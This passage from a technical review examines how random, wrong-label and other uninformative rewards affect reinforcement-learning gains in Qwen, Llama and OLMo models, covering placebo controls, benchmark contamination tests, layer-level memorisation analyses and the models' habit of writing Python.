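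Subtracting the placebo's gain removes this effect only if it is equally strong in both runs. It may not be, because an informative reward changes the model's probabilities differently and so changes which tokens reach the clipping limits. The remedy is to repeat the runs with the new reward, its placebo and the ground-truth reward under an algorithm without clipping, such as RLOO. Suppose the new reward gains 12 points and the placebo 7 under GRPO, but 6 and 0 under RLOO. The reward-specific gain is 5 points under GRPO and 6 under RLOO, so it does not depend much on the algorithm. If the RLOO gains were 1 and 0, most of the original 5 points would depend on something particular to GRPO.

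The runs being compared must make the same number of updates. A run with eight updates per set of rollouts makes 800 updates in 100 steps, whereas a run with one update per set needs 800 steps and eight times as many rollouts to match it. Deleting the clip function avoids the extra rollouts but risks the kind of breakdown that occurred with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, so the report should show full curves and the size of the updates.

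Researchers can record several useful quantities during training with almost no extra work. The shares of tokens above the upper clipping limit and below the lower one show where clipping acts, although a low share does not prove that clipping has no effect. Entropy shows whether the model is concentrating on outputs it already favored or moving away from them. For a combined reward, researchers should also report how many groups had all answers right or all answers wrong, and how much of the reward variation within each group came from the added term. They can then repeat the run without dividing by the standard deviation. If changing the added term's coefficient makes a difference only without the division, the division had been canceling the coefficient's effect.

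## Repeating the experiment on different model families

The result of an experiment on one model depends on both the new reward and what that model learned in pretraining. Suppose a reward favours long answers. If a model's long answers are usually its correct ones, the reward will raise accuracy and beat a shuffled placebo. If another model writes long answers mainly when it can't solve the problem, the same reward will lower its accuracy. Repeating the experiment on the second model would reveal this difference, which more runs on the first model could not.

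Testing a second size of the same model is a poor substitute for testing a different family. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, share a pretraining corpus. If a reward works on both, their common training data may be the reason, so the second result adds little independent evidence. Testing a second size does help show whether an effect depends on scale. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards took more than 100 steps to help the 1.5B model and raised its AMC score by only 4.9 points.

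### Ten models from three families

Shao and colleagues repeated their comparison of five rewards on eight more models, with the same training questions and settings. Including the two Qwen2.5-Math models, they tested ten models from only three families: Qwen, Meta's Llama, and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Models | MATH-500 score before training | Rewards that brought clear gains |
|---|---|---|
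| Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 1.5B | 49.4% and 36.2% | All five |
| Qwen2.5-7B and 1.5B | 41.6% and 3.0% | Ground truth, majority vote, wrong label, format |
| OLMo2-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT | 9.0% and 21.4% | Ground truth |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | Ground truth, majority vote |

The other three Llama models also gained little or nothing from the placebo rewards, and some got worse. The wrong-label reward showed the clearest difference between the families. It improved all four Qwen models, so a team that tested only on Qwen would have seen every model improve when rewarded for wrong answers.

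The sizes of the gains are harder to compare across families because the untrained scores may be too low by different amounts. Shao and colleagues report a gain of 30.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the rewards that changed how it solved problems. But the untrained model has a higher score under standardised evaluation, so up to 23 of those points could come from a baseline that was too low. Qwen2.5-1.5B's starting score of 3.0% probably reflects unreadable answers as much as poor mathematics. This problem doesn't affect the differences between rewards on the same model.

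### Two published methods on new models

The same team reran two methods that other researchers had proposed based on results with Qwen. TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) applies a majority-vote reward to the unlabelled test questions. One-shot reinforcement learning trains repeatedly on a single question with a known answer. On Qwen models, both roughly matched ordinary training on correct answers, and the one-shot method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 26.0 points. On Llama and OLMo models, they often brought no gain.

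The methods' inventors could object that the reruns used settings chosen for Qwen. Shao and colleagues kept TTRL's original settings and did not search for better ones on each new model. For the one-shot method, they used the same training question for every model, although its inventors suggest that different models may need different questions. They also left out an entropy term from the training objective. On Qwen2.5-7B, their rerun reached 54.8%, while the inventors' own trained model scored 71.2% in the same evaluation. If such changes can lower a Qwen model's score by about 16 points, they could also hide a gain on a Llama model. The reruns are good evidence that the published methods do not transfer unchanged to other model families, but weaker evidence that the underlying ideas cannot work there.

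### The fit between a model and a task

A family's name only roughly describes its models' priors. Chen and colleagues got large gains from random rewards on a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, and any model is better prepared for some tasks than for others. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed measuring the fit between a model and a task directly, using the untrained model's pass@k on the task.

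Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic puzzles using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. By their measure, Qwen fits mathematics well and Llama does not. Both models fit the Operation problems of a logic test called KOR-Bench, but neither fits SynLogic, a collection of 35 types of synthetic puzzle. Neither model could complete Operation questions from their opening words, so memorised test problems probably don't explain the good fit there.

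| Reward | Qwen, MATH-500 | Llama, MATH-500 | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, SynLogic | Qwen, Operation | Llama, Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 40.8% | 32.5% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 27.2% | 60.4% |
| Ground truth | 71.0% | 38.6% | 42.6% | 21.0% | 82.4% | 76.0% |
| Majority vote | 69.4% | 37.7% | 2.8% | 1.5% | 56.4% | 67.2% |
| Format only | 55.3% | 31.5% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 37.2% | 68.8% |
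| Random | 57.5% | 26.8% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 53.6% | 69.2% |

Correct rewards helped in every column. Random rewards raised both models' scores on Operation, by 26.4 points for Qwen and 8.8 for Llama, but lowered Llama's mathematics score by 5.7. Uninformative rewards can therefore raise scores for models other than Qwen, and their effect on the same model can differ between tasks.

Wu and colleagues found the same dependence in other surprising results:

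- **Training on one question.** A single question chosen by the inventors' method brought Qwen to 65.2% on MATH-500, and two random choices brought it to 58.7% and 63.0%. On Llama, the same three choices gave between 30.3% and 33.1%, hardly different from the untrained 32.5%.
- **TTRL.** On SynLogic, it added 0.3 points for Qwen and nothing for Llama. On Operation, it added 28.4 and 23.2 points.
- **Learning only from failures.** This method ignores correct rollouts and only makes wrong ones less likely. Qwen reached 68.7% on MATH-500 this way, close to the 71.0% of full training. On SynLogic it stayed at 1.5%, while learning only from successes brought it to 24.8%.

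Fit predicts these results only roughly. Random rewards added 8.7 points for Qwen on SynLogic, where the fit is poor. On KOR-Bench's Counterfactual problems, where the fit is supposedly good, rewarding wrong labels lowered both models' scores. TTRL raised Llama's MATH-500 score by 8.7 points, more than the 6.1 points gained with the ground-truth reward, although TTRL had the advantage of training on the test questions. The idea would be easier to test if researchers chose a value of k and a cut-off for good fit before training.

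### Comparing a reward with both controls

The table from Wu and colleagues leads to a different conclusion about majority vote if one compares it with the controls instead of the untrained model. Measured from the untrained score, the vote gained 28.6 points on mathematics with Qwen and 5.2 with Llama, so it appears more than five times as effective on Qwen. A fairer measure is how much of the ground-truth reward's advantage over a placebo the new reward recovers:

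recovered share = (new reward − placebo) / (ground truth − placebo)

With random rewards as the placebo, training on majority-vote answers achieved (69.4 − 57.5)/(71.0 − 57.5) = 11.9/13.5 ≈ 88% of the gain from training on correct answers for Qwen on MATH-500. For Llama, the share was (37.7 − 26.8)/(38.6 − 26.8) = 10.9/11.8 ≈ 92%. Because random rewards harmed Llama, the format-only reward is a useful second placebo, and it gives 90% for Qwen and 87% for Llama. On mathematics, majority vote therefore produced almost all of the gain over the placebo that correct answers did in both families, although Llama gained less from any reward.

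The logic puzzles give the opposite result. The vote recovered 7% of the advantage over random rewards for Llama on SynLogic and 10% for Qwen on Operation. In the other two cases it did worse than random rewards. One likely reason is that the most common answer is rarely right on puzzles that the model almost never solves, so the vote mostly rewards mistakes.

In these data, the value of the vote depended more on the task than on the model family. The differences of 2 or 3 points on Operation could be due to chance, but the gaps between tasks are much larger.

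### One model at different stages of training

Mao and colleagues varied the prior while keeping the architecture and number of parameters fixed. They took checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its original training and trained each for 500 steps with reinforcement learning on synthetic grade-school arithmetic. For each checkpoint, they compared correct rewards with random ones.

After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither reward helped: correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 0.4 points and random rewards by 0.5. When pretraining ended at 3,896 billion tokens, the model still solved only 2.5% of the problems before training with either reward, but correct rewards now raised its accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from a starting score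 of 13.5%.

This last response was erratic, with four of the eight runs accounting for most of the increase and ending between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. Part of that range must be due to chance, because if half of eight runs gain about 55 points and the rest gain nothing, the standard error of their mean is about 10 points.

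Accuracy before training is a poor guide to how a model will respond. Two checkpoints started at 3.5%, but their best runs with correct rewards ended at 8.5% and 55%. The stages also came at different times for different tasks. After 462 billion tokens, correct rewards brought the model to 97.5% on questions that required looking up invented facts, but only to 8.5% on arithmetic.

The scan also limits what can be concluded about OLMo from the ten-model comparison. The released OLMo2-7B stayed roughly flat on competition mathematics under uninformative rewards, but some of its earlier checkpoints improved greatly on arithmetic under random rewards. A claim that "OLMo does not respond to random rewards" should therefore specify the checkpoint and the task.

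### When a failure counts against a reward

Any new reward would probably have failed on the earliest OLMo-2 checkpoint, because even rewarding correct answers barely improved the model. The same can happen with a model that has already had a lot of training. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, hardly improved under any reward they tested, including the ground-truth reward. If a new reward fails on such a model, the failure is not evidence against the reward.

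Every model in a study needs its own run with the ground-truth reward. If the model improves with that reward but not with the new one, it was able to learn from the training, so the failure counts against the new reward. If it improves with neither, the cause may be the model, the difficulty of the questions or the training settings. It makes sense to do the ground-truth run first and adjust the settings until it works. The search for good settings should then be equally thorough for the new reward, or the comparison will favour the ground-truth reward.

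The size of the ground-truth gain also matters, and it can change with the stage of training. The developers' report *Olmo 3* (2025) compares two starting points for the same reinforcement learning. One version had learned from written examples, and the other had also learned from pairs of better and worse answers. After 1,000 steps, the first had risen from 57.6% to 62.4% on the 2025 AIME problems and the second from 62.7% to 64.2%. The weaker version appears to have gained about three times as much, though the exact ratio is unreliable because each score comes from a single run.

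### Changing the prior directly

Two existing models differ in many ways, including their data, architecture and developers, so comparing them cannot isolate why a reward works on one and not the other. Clay and colleagues instead took one model and changed how likely it was to produce a particular answer, a film quotation. The reward was 1 if the output contained the quotation, minus a penalty for length.

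They made two altered versions of each model. They fine-tuned one on a mixture of 20% the target and 80% other film quotations, which kept it from forgetting everything else, and trained the other to avoid the target. Then they ran the same reinforcement learning on the original model and both altered versions.

| Model | Raised: before → after | Unaltered: before → after | Suppressed: before → after |
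|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.5% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.3% → 0.7% | 0% → 0% |

The percentages are the probability that the model produces the quotation. The reward is perfectly accurate in every cell, but the results range from complete success to complete failure, depending on how often the algorithm had a success to reinforce. At a starting probability of 3.5%, about 25% of groups of eight rollouts contain the quotation, but at 0.5% only about 4% do. The largest model failed and a smaller one succeeded because the smaller one was more likely to produce the quotation before training.

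The same pattern appeared on the AIME problem where partial credit had worked so well. When Clay and colleagues raised the probability of the correct answer to 26.6%, a plain right-or-wrong reward brought the model's success rate to 85.9%, compared with 10.2% for the unaltered version. When they suppressed the answer, the success rate stayed at zero even with partial credit for intermediate steps, although the model learned to earn much of that credit.

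This is stronger evidence about the role of the prior than any comparison of released models, because the versions share an architecture and nearly all of their training. However, training a model to avoid an answer may also damage related abilities. The tasks also involve a single target, so they cannot show how a habit spreads to new problems. Clay and colleagues did not combine the altered versions with random rewards, so the experiment tests only how the effect of informative rewards depends on the prior.

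A study of a new reward could use the same method. If researchers suspect that their reward works only because the model already checks its answers by substitution, they could make one version of the model that checks more often and one that rarely checks, then train each with the new reward, a placebo and the ground-truth reward. If the new reward's gain over the placebo disappears in the version that rarely checks, but the ground-truth gain remains, the new reward depends on the model already checking its answers.

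### OLMo 3 and other recent models

Clay and colleagues cite *Olmo 3*, which tested OLMo 3 with random rewards, for the finding that the model's scores do not rise artificially. In their own experiments, OLMo 3 got worse under random rewards on both narrow and broad sets of prompts. It is therefore a useful model to test alongside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If a new reward improves OLMo 3, the improvement is less likely to come from a tendency to improve under almost any reward.

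However, Mao and colleagues found that random rewards produced large gains on some mid-training checkpoints of OLMo 3, though the gains appeared later in mid-training than they did in OLMo-2. On SmolLM2-1.7B, a small model from another developer, correct rewards produced substantial gains and random rewards only weak ones at the checkpoints they tested.

### A new reward on four families

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, tested a new reward on Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models. The reward depends on a second model, the verifier, which reads each answer and assigns a probability to every token:

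reward for token t = log(probability that the verifier gives to token t, given the question and the preceding tokens)

The reward is highest when the verifier assigns the text a high probability. Computing it requires no answer key. Because the verifier is a separate model, the trained model cannot raise its reward merely by becoming more confident in its own answers. Gorbett and Shirazi used a Gemma model as the verifier and trained on prompts from a collection of general requests. Two language models then compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's on 805 other prompts. A win rate of 50% means that the judges chose the two models' answers equally often.

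| Starting model | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 71.4% |
| OLMo-1B-SFT | 61.4% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 61.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 52.5% |

All six results are gains, which is a better record than most proposals have, and the gains do not depend on Qwen. But with 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is up to 1.8 points, so the last two results are close to what chance could produce.

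The larger problem is that Gorbett and Shirazi tested a placebo, a verifier with random weights, only on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The model trained with this placebo beat its starting point 55.8% of the time, while models trained with real verifiers did so between 59.2% and 70.0% of the time. On this one model, the verifier's knowledge clearly contributed. The 55.0% for Llama-3.2-1B is no higher than the placebo result for Qwen, and without a Llama placebo we can't tell how much of it came from the reward's information. Also, unlike a reward drawn at random, the placebo always gives the same text the same score, so it could favour certain words or lengths.

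The same comparison casts doubt on a rival method that rewards a model's own confidence. The method's win rate on Qwen2.5-0.5B was 58.0%, only 2.2 points above the placebo's.

The study also does not test whether the reward favours sound reasoning. Its judges compared answers to everyday requests, and a false statement can be unsurprising to the verifier if it sounds natural. Before training, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct answered "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. After training, it gave the same answer but falsely added that Canberra is the country's largest city and lies on the northern coast. The study does show that the reward can improve answers, as rated by the judges, in four families of small models, and that the verifier's knowledge matters in one of them.

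### Reading a table of rewards and models

In the following invented results, each number is a gain in points over the same model's untrained score.

| Model | Placebo | Ground truth | New reward | Reward-specific gain | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +18 | +28 | +24 | 6 | 60% |
| B | −4 | +8 | +3 | 7 | 58% |
| C | +1 | +15 | +2 | 1 | 7% |
| D | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | Not meaningful |
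| E | +17 | +18 | +18 | 1 | Not meaningful |

The controls change the interpretation of the new reward's results. Without them, the reward would seem to work very well on A and E and fail on the rest.

The new reward's gains on models A and B were very different, 24 points on one and 3 on the other, but on both it beat the placebo by about the same amount and recovered about the same share of the ground-truth advantage. If A and B come from different families, this is the best evidence in the table that the reward's information is useful with more than one prior.

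Model C learned well from correct answers but gained almost nothing from the new reward, which is evidence against the reward. The next step is to check whether the reward scores C's correct rollouts above its wrong ones. If it does, the problem may be in the training, for example in the scale of the reward or in too few groups with differing scores.

Model D did not learn from any of the rewards, so its zero should not count as a failure. On model E, the placebo did as well as the ground truth, so the experiment cannot distinguish a good reward from a useless one. In both cases the formula divides by 1, so a small error in any score would greatly change the share. Researchers should report these models but leave them out of any average of the shares.

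The share can also exceed 100%, as it could for the partial credit that Clay and colleagues used on the AIME problem. If it does, researchers should check that the new reward contains no extra hints about the answer.

### Choosing the models

No fixed number of models is enough, but some combinations are much more informative than others. A study should choose its models before testing the new reward, using these criteria:

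- **Different origins.** The models should come from different developers and have different pretraining data. Two models that learned from the same teacher's written solutions share part of their prior, even if one is a Llama and the other a Qwen.
- **A clear response to correct answers.** The ground-truth reward should beat the placebo by much more than the variation between runs.
- **Different responses to random rewards.** At least one model should stay flat or get worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can still be in the study, but as the model on which a high score is least informative.
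- **Different levels of fit.** Pass@k on the training task shows whether a model has correct answers to reinforce. A study that includes only well-fitted models cannot tell whether the reward helps with unfamiliar tasks.
- **A documented history.** The report should give the exact checkpoint and describe any earlier fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Models with open training data and saved checkpoints, such as OLMo, let researchers trace a difference to its origin.

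The computing time adds up quickly. Each run by Shao and colleagues took about 24 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. Testing three models with three rewards and five seeds would take 45 such runs, or about 8,640 processor-hours. A team without that much computing time could use smaller models, or test only two families and add a second task. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, a weakness of majority vote appeared when the task changed from mathematics to logic puzzles, but not when the family changed from Qwen to Llama.

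## Memorised answers and existing habits as sources of the gain

Training can raise a benchmark score by bringing out two things the model acquired in pretraining: memorised solutions to the test problems and useful habits, such as writing out a calculation as code. A memorised solution helps only with its own problem, but a habit can also help with new ones. A study of a new reward should therefore test on problems whose solutions the model has not memorised, and measure how much of the gain depends on habits the model already had.

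### Completing a question from its opening words

Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's earlier training data. Most developers do not release that data, so outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, a team based mainly at Fudan University tested for memorisation by cutting each problem off after 40%, 60% or 80% of its text and having the model continue with its most likely tokens. If the continuation exactly matches a long stretch of the missing text, the model has very probably seen the problem before. Given the opening "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of a MATH-500 question about powers of 2 and then answered it correctly, while Llama3.1-8B made up a different question.

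The table gives the share of problems that each model completed word for word from the first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Fudan team also counted how often the continuation contained the correct answer. Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the correct answer 53.6% of the time and Llama3.1-8B 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, the figures were 2.0% and 1.0%. MinervaMath, a 272-problem set from 2022, shows almost no sign of contamination, so a test's age alone does not show whether it is contaminated.

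A test that asks a model to complete a problem's text has to cut the text early enough that the model can't easily guess the rest. Given the first 80% of the text, Llama3.1-8B completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems, which did not exist when Meta trained it. The missing 20% is short and often formulaic, so a model can guess it. Running the same test on new problems and on an unrelated model shows how often models guess the ending correctly.

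Researchers should test the base model for contamination, because further training can hide the signs of it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that most detection scores fell after reinforcement learning, in one case from 69.2 to 53.9.

Uncontaminated training questions do not solve the problem either, because a model can still remember the test problems from earlier training. Chen and colleagues checked that none of their training sets appeared among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math and concluded that their training data was uncontaminated, but they measured progress on MATH-500. The problem is not limited to one generation of models or to mathematics, as the Fudan team reports similar results for Qwen3 on mathematics and for Qwen2.5 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

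Completing a question shows that the model has seen it, but not that a memorised answer caused a later gain. If the base model already solves a memorised problem, that problem cannot add to the gain. A more informative analysis would divide the problems that the base model gets wrong into those whose questions it can complete and those whose questions it cannot. If training brings out memorised answers, the model should newly solve a larger share of the first group than of the second. The two groups need to be of similar difficulty, since well-known problems may also be easier.

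### Problems the model cannot have seen

To rule out memorised answers, the Fudan team wrote a program to generate a set of arithmetic problems called RandomCalculation. Each problem is an expression built from whole numbers from 0 to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The expressions take between 1 and 20 steps to work out, with 1,000 problems for each number of steps. The model may have been trained on arithmetic, but it cannot have been trained on these expressions.

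Many of the answers have long decimals, so a right-or-wrong reward would almost never pay out. The team used a graded one instead:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 50 and the model says 50.2, it earns 1 − 0.1 − 0.002 ≈ 0.90.

The team then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, once with 5-step problems and once with 10-step ones. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, and its average reward rose above the best the untrained model achieved in 16 attempts. Two runs with random rewards were unstable and brought no reliable gain. Rewarding the majority's wrong answers did little, and rewarding every wrong answer quickly ruined performance. The small gains from uninformative rewards on 5-step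 problems faded on the 10-step ones.

The Fudan team concludes that contamination is the main reason why random rewards help Qwen on MATH-500. The RandomCalculation experiment is good evidence that correct rewards can teach this model something when it has no answers to remember. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the MATH-500 gains, because it also differs from the MATH-500 experiment in the kind of problem, the training questions and the correct reward. A habit that helps with competition problems might be useless for long calculations, so habits could also explain why random rewards fail on RandomCalculation.

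Part of the improvement may also consist of better approximations, because the team plotted the graded reward instead of the share of exact answers. If the correct answer is 6,490, an answer of 6,000 still earns about 0.46.

Shao and colleagues made a closer comparison by testing the same trained models on two years of the AIME competition. On AIME 2024, their three placebo rewards had raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by about 10 points. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the training data of every model in the study, the rewards other than the ground truth changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. We would expect smaller gains in 2025 if memory had inflated the 2024 ones. But each competition has only 30 problems, so the gains amount to about three extra problems solved in 2024 and at most one or two in 2025. The 2025 problems may also have been harder for this model.

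Changing the numbers in an old problem offers a third kind of clean test. It makes a remembered answer wrong but leaves the method the same. Shao and colleagues observed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered correctly after such changes, which a store of memorised answers could not explain. When they told the same problems through a different story, however, the model stopped writing code. It may therefore remember which method goes with a familiar kind of question. A study can include all three versions of each problem:

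| Version of the problem | Remembered answer | Familiar method |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Helps | Helps |
| New numbers | Misleads | Helps |
| New numbers and a new story | Misleads | May no longer come to light |

If a reward's gain over its placebo disappears as soon as the numbers change, the reward was mainly helping the model recall answers.

### Signs of memory inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memory in the model's internal workings. They began with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text:

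perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ) )

where T is the number of tokens and P(yₜ) is the probability that the model gives to token t after reading everything before it. If every token has a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4. If every token has a probability of 0.5, it is 2.

One study measured perplexity after 0, 50, 100 and 150 steps of training on wrong labels. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the perplexity of the correct answers fell while that of the full text, including the question, rose. The model became worse at predicting the questions but better at predicting their correct answers, even though the training had rewarded wrong ones. For Llama and OLMo models, both perplexities rose. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's perplexity stayed high.

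Yan and colleagues interpret the divergence as evidence that the model takes a shortcut from the question to a remembered answer. The rise for the full text is probably a general side effect, since it also occurred in the other families. The fall for the answers is more distinctive, but a model that had learned better methods would also give correct answers a higher probability. Plotting the same curves for a model trained on correct labels would show whether the pattern is specific to memory.

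The Fudan team looked for memorised answers by comparing the model's answers before and after training using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. After training with random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500, 0.25 on 5-step arithmetic and 0.25 on 10-step arithmetic. After training with correct rewards, it was 0.56, 0.23 and 0.19. The team takes the high overlap on MATH-500 as a sign of recall, but a model that already had a consistent way of solving such problems would also give similar answers before and after training.

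### Which layers are involved

Qwen2.5-Math-7B processes text through a stack of 28 layers. To find where the change had taken place, Yan and colleagues copied internal activity from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, and checked whether the base model's accuracy recovered. Recovery was high up to layers 18–20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. It was also stronger when they copied the feed-forward blocks, which researchers often regard as a model's store of facts, than the attention heads, which move information between tokens. Yan and colleagues propose that layers 18–20 trigger the recall of a stored answer and that the layers from 21 onwards adapt to that signal.

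Copying activity shows where useful information is present, but not whether the model memorised that information. More direct tests changed the trained model itself. Yan and colleagues restored some layers to their state before training, then measured accuracy on "leaked" problems, which they define as those the model got wrong before training and right afterwards.

| Model | Leaked MATH-500 problems | Leaked MinervaMath problems |
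|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 98% | 88% |
| Trained model with layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |
| Trained model with layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| Base model | 78% | 50% |

Restoring layers 18–20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath, so these layers contribute part of the gain. Keeping the training only in layers 18–22 gave 46% accuracy on the MinervaMath problems, below the base model's 50%, so layers 18–20 are not enough on their own. Restoring them had a larger effect in the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where accuracy on 38 leaked problems fell from 39.5% to 2.6%.

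The main weakness is that the definition of a leaked problem covers every problem the model newly solved, whether through recall, a better method or luck. The base model had by definition failed the leaked problems before, but it solved 78% of those from MATH-500 in this experiment, so chance or different test settings must explain many of the original failures. MinervaMath is also a doubtful choice of contaminated test, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of its 272 questions in the Fudan team's test. Partial questions provide better evidence of recall. After training, the model completed leaked MATH-500 questions more accurately than before, but Yan and colleagues found no such improvement on LiveMathBench.

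They also strengthened or weakened ten selected neurons in a layer while the model was answering. At layer 18, this raised accuracy on the contaminated tests by 4.4 points or lowered it by 3.8. There was no consistent effect on the clean test. However, the selection favoured neurons whose output matched the correct answer, so strengthening them could help a model whether it had worked out the answer or remembered it.

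A final experiment weakened the neurons only when a classifier flagged a problem as likely leaked, based on activity at layer 19. This happened for 79 of 128 newly solved MATH-500 problems, and the model lost 19 of the 128 correct answers (about 15%). That loss is the clearest evidence that some of the new successes depended on this mechanism. The intervention never ran on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so the scores there could not change and do not show that weakening the neurons would have been harmless.

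The mechanism may also be specific to one generation of models. Qwen3-8B showed signs of contamination in the partial-question test, but copying its activity layer by layer did not produce the recovery seen in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### Gains that memory cannot explain

Memorisation probably explains part of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement on MATH-500, but random rewards must also raise scores in other ways. They helped some models on newly generated arithmetic and on logic problems that showed no sign of memorisation. Oertell and colleagues found that GRPO favours likely options even in a bandit problem, which has no text to remember. Chen and colleagues also argue that uninformative rewards can help where there is no contamination.

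These results fit together if the algorithm strengthens whatever the model is already likely to produce. The Fudan team gives an explanation of this kind: clipping favours likely tokens, and a remembered solution consists of such tokens. A well-practised method also consists of likely tokens, so the clipping bias gives no reason to prefer memory over habit as the explanation for a particular gain.

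### The habit of writing Python

The best-documented habit is what Shao and colleagues call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes a Python program in the middle of a solution and then generates the supposed output itself, since nothing runs the program. When asked for the distance between two points, it wrote code for the distance formula, gave the output as 10.816653826391969, and correctly converted this to 3√13.

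Before training, 65.0% of the model's MATH-500 answers contained code. Under the format-only and wrong-label rewards, the share rose to about 90% within 15 steps. Under random rewards, it rose more slowly, to 95.6%. Under the ground-truth reward, it rose at first, then fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language.

Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time. For answers without code, the 2025 version of the paper gives 28.0% in its introduction and 35.0% in a table. The overall score shows which is right:

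0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 ≈ 49.4

This matches the reported 49.4%, whereas 35.0 would give 51.8%. The 35.0 is probably the percentage of answers without code, copied into the wrong column.

The same habit can be harmful in another model:

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
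| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

The two specialised mathematics models do better with code, and the other two do worse. The remaining models in the study, including OLMo2-7B and the Llama models, hardly ever wrote code. A reward that happens to encourage code would therefore look good on Qwen2.5-Math and bad on OLMo2-7B-SFT, without measuring how well either model reasons. These comparisons don't prove that code causes the difference, since a model may choose code for problems that suit code.

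### Where the extra correct answers came from

Shao and colleagues divided the test problems into four groups according to whether the model used code before and after training. They then calculated each group's partial contribution:

C = (increase in correct answers within the group) / (increase in correct answers overall)

The format-only reward makes a convenient example. After 150 steps, the model solved 110 more of the 500 problems than before.

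| Method before → after | Problems | Change in correct answers | Partial contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code → code | 314 | +21 | 19% |
| Code → language | 11 | −2 | −2% |
| Language → code | 152 | +83 | 75% |
| Language → language | 23 | +8 | 7% |

The contributions add up to 100%, apart from rounding, and a group that gets worse has a negative contribution. Averaged over the five rewards, problems where the model switched from language to code contributed 58.3% of the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 78.7% for the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. For Qwen2.5-7B, which does worse with code, 93.9% of the gain came from problems where it switched from code to language.

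The average is 58.3%, but the results differ greatly between rewards. The next table shows how accuracy changed on problems that the model had first tried to solve in language. For the last two rewards, the group sizes are calculated from the totals because some labels in the original figure repeat those for another reward.

| Reward | Switched to code | Stayed with language | Contribution of the switched problems |
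|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 72 problems, +50.0 points | 103 problems, +60.2 points | 25% |
| Majority vote | 119 problems, +57.1 points | 56 problems, +51.8 points | 50% |
| Format only | 152 problems, +54.6 points | 23 problems, +34.8 points | 75% |
| Wrong label | 129 problems, +55.0 points | 46 problems, +39.1 points | 59% |
| Random | 142 problems, +45.1 points | 33 problems, +48.5 points | 82% |

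Under random rewards, the problems on which the model switched from language to code account for 82% of the gain, largely because there are so many of them. Accuracy rose slightly more on the 33 problems where the model kept using language, so something other than code must have improved those answers. Better formatting or less repetition could have helped both groups. The groups are not strictly comparable, because the model chose its method for each problem and the 33 were easier to begin with.

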